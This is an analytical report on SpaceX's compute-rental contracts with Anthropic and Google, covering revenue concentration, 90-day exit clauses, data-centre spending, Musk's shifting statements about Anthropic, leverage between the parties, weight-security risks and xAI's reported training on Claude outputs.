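The US government was SpaceX's largest customer before 2026 and supplied 20.9 per cent of its 2025 revenue (Phillips, 2026, *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures*). In the third quarter, only one customer besides Customer B supplied more than a tenth of revenue, at 16.6 per cent. 杨 suggests in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* that this customer may be several government agencies counted together. If so, the government paid SpaceX about $2.4 billion in the quarter, more than twice its quarterly average in 2025.

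The 49 per cent figure will be too high if SpaceX's other revenue grows. Google's fee alone should lower it, since that fee rose to the full $920 million a month in October. Google supplied less than a tenth of third-quarter revenue, or under $1.46 billion. If Google also paid its full fee for three months, Anthropic's share would be 43 to 46 per cent.

### Whether rentals bring in over half of revenue

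According to SpaceX's third-quarter report, Customer B supplied 34.5 per cent of revenue and Google less than 10 per cent, so the two together supplied less than 44.5 per cent. These figures don't support Udinmwen's claim in late November that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google.

Udinmwen may have been thinking of the whole AI segment, which brought in 52 per cent of revenue. That segment also sells advertising on X, Grok subscriptions and Cursor's software. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* made a similar mistake in August, attributing the segment's revenue almost entirely to renting out GPUs. The new cloud agreements supplied $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in revenue, about 62 per cent.

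The claim may soon be true. If both customers paid their full fees and the rest of the business stayed as it was in the third quarter, the two would supply 56 to 60 per cent of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX has not yet reported results for such a quarter.

Musk has set a target of $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, according to 杨. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $58.3 billion a year. Moving Anthropic and Google to their full fees would add $22 billion to $28 billion to that figure, more than half of the increase SpaceX needs to reach the target.

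### Whether SpaceX could find other tenants

SpaceX's claim that it could easily rent the chips to someone else looked well supported in June. Four days after SpaceX's lawyers wrote to the SEC, Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs at a higher average price than Anthropic was paying. Reflection AI became a customer the following month.

Anthropic is reportedly giving back the H200s, and SpaceX was advertising them below the market price in November. This suggests that SpaceX can find new tenants but may have to accept a lower rent.

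Replacing all of Anthropic's spending would be much harder. At the full rate, Anthropic pays more than three times as much as Google, and SpaceX would have 90 days to find customers who would spend as much. SpaceX could use the chips for its own models instead, as it told the SEC, but they would then earn no rent.

Anthropic is also most likely to leave when SpaceX would have the most trouble replacing it. In a glut, Anthropic could rent cheaper capacity elsewhere, but so could SpaceX's other potential tenants. Other companies would want the chips in a shortage, when Anthropic would want them too. Anthropic has other capacity on the way. AMD has agreed to supply up to two gigawatts, with the first due in the first half of 2027, and the data-centre company TeraWulf is due to deliver about 0.4 gigawatts from late that year, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

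A wider range of customers would reduce this risk. EconoTimes reports that the analyst Craig Moffett thinks SpaceX's expansion needs customers from outside the technology industry. SpaceX's known large tenants all develop AI models, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt them all at once.

### What the right to cancel shows

SpaceX's argument about the 90-day notice has some logic. According to Musk, SpaceX itself asked for the short term, and a company that insists on being able to end a contract presumably believes it can manage without it. SpaceX told the SEC that it negotiated for the clause partly for this flexibility.

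But the clause also lets Anthropic leave. A company that gets a third of its revenue from one customer is more exposed if that customer can leave in three months than if it must stay for three years. The right to cancel shows how short the two sides' commitment is, but not how much business SpaceX would lose if Anthropic left.

The October terms weaken SpaceX's June argument further, at least for now. SpaceX said that the right to cancel was inconsistent with dependence, but neither company can now cancel until the longer non-cancellable periods end. The same change makes SpaceX's revenue safer through the winter. Once the periods end, SpaceX can make the argument again, but the monthly fee will be two and a half times as large as it was in June.

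SpaceX's quarterly reports do not show this change. In August, SpaceX told investors that customers could generally cancel cloud agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". That wording fits both the three months in the June prospectus and the longer periods in Anthropic's S-1. In its October report, SpaceX said this risk had not materially changed.

SpaceX has counted its future sales more cautiously. It reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales from cloud agreements signed in the second quarter, although the Anthropic and Google contracts would have brought in about $75 billion over their full terms. Under the June terms, Anthropic had to pay at most $7.5 billion before it could end its contract, and Google owed about $5.5 billion at the full rate before it could end its own. Those sums total $13 billion, so SpaceX seems to have counted little more than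 the payments its customers could not cancel.

SpaceX will probably have to decide again whether to file the contracts, and whether its June reasoning still holds when one customer supplies more than a third of its revenue. Companies normally file a material contract with the periodic report for the quarter in which they signed it. For anything signed in October, that is SpaceX's annual report for 2026, due in early 2027.

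### The cost of the data centres

SpaceX is spending far more on its AI business than Anthropic is paying it. AI accounted for $15.8 billion of the company's $18.4 billion of capital spending in the second quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and for another $16.4 billion in the third. The first quarter's $7.7 billion brings the nine-month total to about $40 billion. The AI segment's revenue over the same period was $10.9 billion, including about $6.6 billion from Customer B.

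SpaceX can afford this for some time. The Primer Desk reports that it raised $85.7 billion by selling shares and $25 billion by selling notes, and had about $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. Starlink and its related services were the only profitable part of the company in the second quarter, with an operating profit of $1.66 billion.

On 25 October, Musk said SpaceX had closed a further $40 billion of debt financing for GPUs. He credited its investment-grade rating and its revenue from Starlink and launches, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt for GPUs* (2026). Most of the debt is callable, so SpaceX can repay it early. That would save interest if borrowing became cheaper, but SpaceX would still owe the money if the chips stood idle.

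Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reports that the new chips are due in the first half of 2027 and that total capital spending could reach $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic will therefore get its first chance to leave just as SpaceX is receiving tens of billions of dollars' worth of additional GPUs. The $40 billion debt equals about 13 months of Anthropic's full fees, but by then Anthropic's firm commitment will have fallen to about three months.

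Musk has argued that SpaceX is safer than other companies that rent out AI chips because it has other sources of revenue. *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that he expects many of those companies to fail or merge. He is probably right that SpaceX is safer than they are, but Starlink's profits are small next to SpaceX's AI spending. At the second quarter's rate, they would take about six years to cover $40 billion.

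Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* is much more optimistic. An early draft of SpaceX's S-1 put the cost of Colossus II's first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. Morningstar concluded that Anthropic's original fee would pay back the investment in under a month.

That cost almost certainly leaves out most of the chips. SpaceX's computing capacity grew by about 0.4 gigawatts in the second quarter, while its AI segment spent $15.8 billion, or roughly $40 million per megawatt. Some of that money paid for capacity that would open later, but that is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference. At $40 million per megawatt, SpaceX would need about 19 months of rent at Anthropic's estimated June price to cover the cost, or about 10 months at Google's price. Neither figure includes electricity or staff. SpaceX can make a good profit at these prices, but only if its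 tenants stay well beyond the notice period.

### Renting out chips or using them for Grok

In May SpaceX told investors, in a passage Willison quotes, that it would use its chips to train and run its own models, including Grok 5, which was then in training at Colossus II, and would rent "select compute capacity" to others. WIRED reported that the company called this its "dual monetization strategy" and wrote that it had enough capacity for both. But the same document listed among its risks that SpaceX needed significantly more AI chips than it could currently get.

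When SpaceX uses a chip for Grok, it gives up the rent that someone else would pay for it. At Google's price, using 10,000 GPUs for a year costs SpaceX about $1 billion in lost rent, if it could have rented them out. A product with few paying users is unlikely to earn that much.

Musk has apparently reached a similar conclusion. The New York Times reported in November that he had told staff that renting out computing capacity paid better than Grok. He also reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Udinmwen adds that Musk warned engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. The group chat's name may have been a joke or an attempt to shame staff into working harder, so it is poor evidence that he has decided to give up on Grok.

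The cuts to Grok Imagine, which also generates video, are firmer evidence. SpaceX laid off around 60 people who had worked on it, most of the team, in about a week in mid-November, according to people cited in The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, so ending most of this work could free chips for tenants. But SpaceX may also have cut the team because the product was doing badly, and it has not published how many chips Grok Imagine used.

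SpaceX is still investing heavily in some of its own AI. In August it bought Cursor for $60 billion to help it catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes an account from five unnamed insiders that Musk told Cursor's staff at about that time that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. SpaceX seems to be concentrating on coding, where customers pay well, and cutting back on projects that earn less than it could get by renting out the chips they use.

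SpaceX becomes more dependent on its tenants as it closes its own AI projects. In June it could plausibly say that its own models would use any chips Anthropic gave up, but it will have fewer uses for those chips with each project it closes.

### Musk's claim that Anthropic wants ten more gigawatts

On 18 November Musk said that Anthropic would probably want another ten gigawatts of capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and Musk has an interest in advertising strong demand because he borrowed $40 billion for chips a few weeks earlier.

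IBTimes UK reports that he expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts running by the end of 2027, about nine times the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX reported for the second quarter of 2026. If SpaceX reached 13 gigawatts and Anthropic took ten on top of what it rents now, those ten alone would be more than three-quarters of the total.

Anthropic probably could not pay for ten gigawatts at current prices. That much capacity would cost $250 billion to $500 billion a year, based on the robonomics newsletter's estimates of what SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google under the June contracts. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company would need to increase its revenue several times over, pay far less per gigawatt, or take the capacity gradually over many years.

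## Musk's criticism of Anthropic and the risks of renting from a rival

Musk repeatedly attacked Anthropic in the months before the deal, but he now advertises its demand for SpaceX's chips. Soon after the companies announced the deal, he wrote on X that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. No published contract term matches that condition, but once the non-cancellable periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can end the agreements on 90 days' notice without giving a reason.

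### What Musk has said about Anthropic

- **September 2025:** Musk wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes" for Anthropic. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* quotes the remark, and 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026) dates it.
- **January 2026:** He complained that Anthropic had cut off xAI engineers' access to Claude's newest coding features, but conceded that it had made something special in coding.
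- **12 February:** Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Musk replied that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men", which he called "misanthropic and evil". Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'* describes the exchange, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Anthropic AI Models 'Evil'* gives the date.
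- **10 March:** He shared a post by the activist Holly Elmore telling Anthropic's staff to quit, and asked whether there was "a more hypocritical company", according to MindStudio's *XAI Is Dead*.
- **6 May:** On the deal, Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and was impressed by what they did to make Claude good for humanity. NDTV quotes him as saying that no one "set off my evil detector".
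- **About 22 May:** He posted a clip of a chimpanzee using a hammer and nails, with the caption "Humans using Mythos as seen by Mythos", Business Today (2026) reported. Mythos is one of Anthropic's most capable models.
- **9 July:** "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," Musk wrote, calling it "obviously currently the leader in AI". He was answering a user who said he could "kill" the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).
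- **November:** Musk joked that Anthropic might itself create the superintelligence it fears, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported on the 11th.

In his July post, Musk retracted only part of his earlier criticism, though headlines suggested he had retracted more. He wrote that he had been wrong about Anthropic and that it now led the field, which takes back his September prediction that it could not win. It does not take back his February complaint that Claude was prejudiced, because a model can be both prejudiced and the best available. His praise in May comes closer to doing so, but it was too general to retract such a specific complaint.

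### Conditions for taking the chips back

Musk wrote that SpaceX could take its chips back from a company whose AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", in a post reproduced in Willison (2026), *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. The companies' press release had no such condition, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract did. Newswav's *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* adds that Musk set no threshold for harm. NDTV nevertheless wrote of an alleged "Humanity Clause" in the contract, using the wording of Musk's post.

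He made further statements about the chips on 28 May and in the July post. Parameter and Gizmodo quote the May statements, and the Star-Telegram quotes the July post at greater length. The table compares his statements with the two companies' published terms.

| What Musk wrote on X | Date | Published contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX can reclaim the chips if Anthropic's AI harms humanity | Early May | No such condition |
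| A "180 day lease", then 90 days' notice | 28 May | Three months, then 90 days' notice, under the June terms |
| SpaceX might need the chips back if compute gets "super tight" | 28 May | No such condition, but giving notice requires no reason |
| SpaceX will provide a "reasonable off-ramp" | 28 May | Nothing beyond the 90 days |
| He would never cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly" | 9 July | Nothing beyond the 90 days |

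The companies may have left the harm condition out of their summaries of the contracts. Musk has revealed a real contract term on X before. The Information notes that SpaceX's first public filing left out the initial period, which the company disclosed only after he had posted about it.

But SpaceX corrected that omission within four days, and the terms Cape Fear Advisors quotes from SpaceX's final prospectus and Anthropic's S-1 still include no condition about harm. Investors would have wanted to know if SpaceX could end a contract worth $15 billion a year whenever its chief executive judged that Claude had done harm. The contract most likely has no such clause, or has only the common acceptable-use rules that forbid cloud customers to break the law or attack other computers.

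If the clause exists, it matters most before the non-cancellable periods end, because it could be SpaceX's only way to take the chips back early. After that, it would let SpaceX take them back at most 90 days sooner. Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic. He also noted that xAI had just given its customers about two weeks' notice that it was shutting down several Grok models, including one released in November.

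### Whether the deal contradicts the criticism

Musk accused Claude of hating people for their race or sex, which, if he believed it, was a good reason to keep chips away from it. In February he also wrote that he didn't think Anthropic could do anything to escape its fate. Less than three months after the accusation, he leased Anthropic the whole of the older Colossus site, and Anthropic used the deal to let its subscribers use Claude more. By his own account, about a week of meetings changed his mind. At the time, SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and needed customers for its data centres.

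One explanation for the deal is that SpaceX would earn nothing from chips it left idle. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told Roytburg that the deal was "a very good business decision" because SpaceX had already paid for the data centre, so its main remaining cost was electricity. He expected $3 billion to $4 billion a year in revenue and more than $2.5 billion in cash profit. Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed a fee of $15 billion a year. Profit on that scale explains why Musk made the deal, but it doesn't show whether he had been right about Claude.

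Musk defended the deal by saying that SpaceX also launches satellites for competitors "with fair terms and pricing". But in the same post he promised compute only to AI companies "taking the right steps" to ensure their technology is good for humanity, so renting to Anthropic implies approval of what it does with the compute, which selling a service to a rival normally wouldn't.

Of the possible replies, only a change of mind removes the contradiction. Musk's May and July posts both support that explanation, and his jokes about Mythos and superintelligence are mild enough to be consistent with it. But he also had strong reasons to become friendlier regardless of what he had learned about Claude. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) points to his lawsuit against OpenAI, which is Anthropic's biggest competitor and is run by Sam Altman. Ben Pouladian, a technology market researcher,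 summed up the alliance as "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner" in a post that Axios quotes.

Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* argued that Musk would not have made the deal if he had been ahead. This fits with Musk calling Anthropic the leader in July, a day after he released Grok 4.5. The new model trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 新智元 reports.

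Taken literally, Musk's February post conflicts with the May deal, unless the meetings really persuaded him. He probably never held the view firmly enough to give up billions of dollars for it. If so, SpaceX's financial interests are a better guide than his insults or promises to whether it will keep supplying Anthropic. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg the day after the announcement that there was an 80 per cent chance the deal would still exist in two years. He attributed the remaining risk to Musk, who "can change his mind".

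Anthropic has faced similar questions about its own consistency. Andy Masley, a writer who usually defends data centres against exaggerated environmental claims, wrote that he "would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". Willison agreed, citing the gas turbines that xAI had run there without air permits. Anthropic's fees also support the developer of Grok. Newswav reports that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women in nine days in early 2026, as well as images of minors. Given its stated purpose of benefiting humanity, Anthropic could reasonably have looked elsewhere first, though it had already asked its big cloud suppliers for more capacity than they would provide.

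### Leverage between a supplier and a customer who compete

Leverage is the power to get better terms because the other side would lose more if the deal ended. It depends on how expensive and slow it would be for each side to replace the other. A supplier can credibly threaten to evict a tenant if it could find a new one in a week, but not if its buildings would sit empty for a year.

SpaceX has a further reason to end the agreements because it competes with Anthropic. If it took back the chips Anthropic rents, it would lose the rent, but some of Claude's users might switch to Grok or to Cursor's coding tools. Anthropic's rent also pays for some of the products that compete with Claude.

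Musk would probably gain little from harming Anthropic. Grok was not the second-best model in July, so many customers leaving Claude would have gone to OpenAI or Google. Musk would have given up billions in rent and mainly helped OpenAI, a company he had taken to court. Anthropic therefore has more to fear from his desire to rent chips at a high price than from his desire to sell more Grok subscriptions.

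### If SpaceX gives notice during a shortage

If compute were scarce in spring 2027 and SpaceX gave notice under every agreement on 1 April, Anthropic would keep the chips until 30 June and pay about $9.3 billion for those three months.

SpaceX then loses $3.1 billion for each month the chips stand idle. If it could rent them out again at double the price, the extra rent would make up for each idle month in one month. At a price only 20 per cent higher, that would take five months. SpaceX therefore has little reason to evict Anthropic for a small price increase, but could gain a lot from doing so in a severe shortage.

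Chamath Palihapitiya said on the *All-In* podcast that in a severe shortage, SpaceX could sign Anthropic up again at two or three times the current price, which he called "the kingmaking move", 凤凰网 reports.

Anthropic's revenue limits how much SpaceX could raise its price. At double the price, Anthropic would owe SpaceX $6.2 billion a month, more than its entire revenue of $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If that revenue grew by 20 per cent a quarter, it would reach about $11.7 billion a month by the third quarter of 2027. SpaceX's fee would then equal 53 per cent of revenue at double the price and 79 per cent at triple. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on compute from all suppliers. It could pay more if it raised its own prices, which might be possible if its competitors were also short of chips. But at triple the price, it would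 probably keep only the chips that served its most profitable customers.

Anthropic could not replace the rest within 90 days. Musk says even SpaceX takes eight to nine months to get a data centre running, so new construction would come too late, and in a shortage other suppliers would have few chips to sell. Some customers who left because of tighter usage limits might not come back.

Andrew Moore, who used to run Google Cloud's AI business and now heads the defence company Lovelace AI, is less worried. He told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead, and would work on getting more out of each chip. More efficient software would help, but it could hardly make up for Anthropic losing its most expensive supplier in three months.

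Evicting Anthropic could also damage SpaceX's relations with its other tenants. Google and Reflection AI have similar exit clauses, according to 凤凰网, and would see that SpaceX was prepared to use its own. A well-publicised eviction would also make it harder to win new customers. Moore doubted that SpaceX could easily compete with Amazon's cloud business in any case, partly because large customers choose data centres for their location and their safeguards against failure.

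SpaceX might also want the chips for itself. As The Next Web pointed out in May, the short rental term lets it take back capacity if training Grok requires more. That has become less likely since SpaceX cut back some of its AI projects. But 凤凰网 reports that Deutsche Bank analysts warned in November that SpaceX's computing projects in Texas could be delayed. A delay would leave SpaceX relying for longer on the chips it already has in the Memphis area.

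### If Anthropic gives notice when its own capacity arrives

If Anthropic's long-term suppliers deliver on time and it gives SpaceX notice on 1 October 2027, its payments to SpaceX would stop on 30 December. This would save Anthropic $37.2 billion a year, before the cost of replacement capacity.

By then Anthropic would already have replacement capacity. According to InterCapital, its agreements with Google and Broadcom cover about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU chips between 2027 and 2031, and its deal with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so it would not have to adapt its software from scratch.

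Anthropic's main risk is mistiming its exit from the SpaceX agreements. If it gave notice before the new chips were working and a supplier then missed a deadline, it would run short of computing capacity just after giving up its fallback. If it waited until everything worked, it would pay for both sets of chips during the notice period, including up to $9.3 billion in fees to SpaceX. It would do better to end one agreement first and keep the other until its new capacity had proved reliable.

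SpaceX could hardly replace Anthropic within the 90 days. After it signed Google in June, it took nearly four months to reach Google's full fee in October, and it would probably need several customers of that size to replace Anthropic.

SpaceX would probably have to cut its price as well, because many of its Blackwells would no longer be Nvidia's newest chips. If it had to accept 23 per cent less for everything Anthropic rents, the same discount as on the returned H200s, it would lose about $710 million a month, or $8.6 billion a year, even with every chip in use. That would hurt, but SpaceX would still have the chips and Starlink's revenue. Anthropic has more to fear from a sudden exit, because it could lose business customers for good if SpaceX left during a shortage.

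Musk seems to accept this risk. According to 凤凰网, he responded to discussion of Palihapitiya's remarks by comparing the arrangement to a casino game in which neither side should complain about the result.

### Model weights and customer data on a rival's machines

Renting from a competitor also raises security risks, even if neither company gives notice. To run Claude at Colossus, Anthropic has to load the model's weights onto machines that SpaceX owns. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copied them could run Claude without paying to train it. Customers' requests, which may contain unreleased code or private documents, pass through the same machines.

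Encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Nvidia's H100 and later chips support confidential computing, which blocks a machine's owner from reading the memory while the chip is working. This makes theft harder, but an owner who controls the building still has more opportunity than an outside hacker.

The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quote from the two companies' filings cover capacity, price and exit, but not security. 凤凰网 describes the capacity as dedicated to Anthropic, which would keep other tenants off the machines but would not by itself keep SpaceX out. Even without reading any data, SpaceX could use the electricity that Anthropic's chips draw to estimate how heavily customers use Claude.

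None of the critics quoted above alleges that SpaceX has copied weights or read customers' data. SpaceX also has a strong reason not to, because a proven theft would probably drive away both Anthropic and Google and ruin a business that supplies much of its revenue.

Anthropic already takes a similar risk with Google, which supplies it with chips and sells a competing model, Gemini. But Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose money if they damaged it. InterCapital reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion before April 2026 and then committed up to $25 billion more. Both companies also have long experience of protecting customers' data. SpaceX is not known to own any of Anthropic, and it only began renting out data centres on this scale in May.

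Anthropic could also lose data through carelessness. The Information reported that an xAI employee accidentally deleted important training data and the company lost two to three weeks of work, according to The Decoder's summary, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. The data belonged to xAI, and the mistake doesn't show that Anthropic's data is in danger, but it is a reason for Anthropic to keep copies elsewhere of anything it stores at Colossus.

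### xAI's reported use of Claude's outputs

According to The Information, xAI spent months training its coding models on Claude's answers. Anthropic withdrew xAI's official access in January, but xAI engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, a coding service that gave them indirect access to Claude.

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. The answers serve as worked examples, so a developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude's outputs to train competing systems, as WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) notes. If the account is accurate, xAI broke that rule, and after January it did so knowing that Anthropic had cut it off.

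The Decoder's summary includes no response from Anthropic or xAI. Musk's complaint in January confirms that xAI's engineers had been using Claude, but they could have used it to help write code without training a model on its answers. Musk has admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called this standard industry practice. His admission makes the report about Claude more believable but doesn't prove it. Musk had accused Anthropic in February of stealing training data on a large scale, 新智元 reports.

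Anthropic kept doing business with SpaceX after the accusation became public in early June, and by October it had agreed to pay two and a half times as much per month. It may have doubted the report, settled the matter privately or needed the chips too much to stop renting them. Refusing to rent from SpaceX would not have prevented the reported copying, because xAI's engineers could do it through ordinary accounts, without access to the machines that run Claude.
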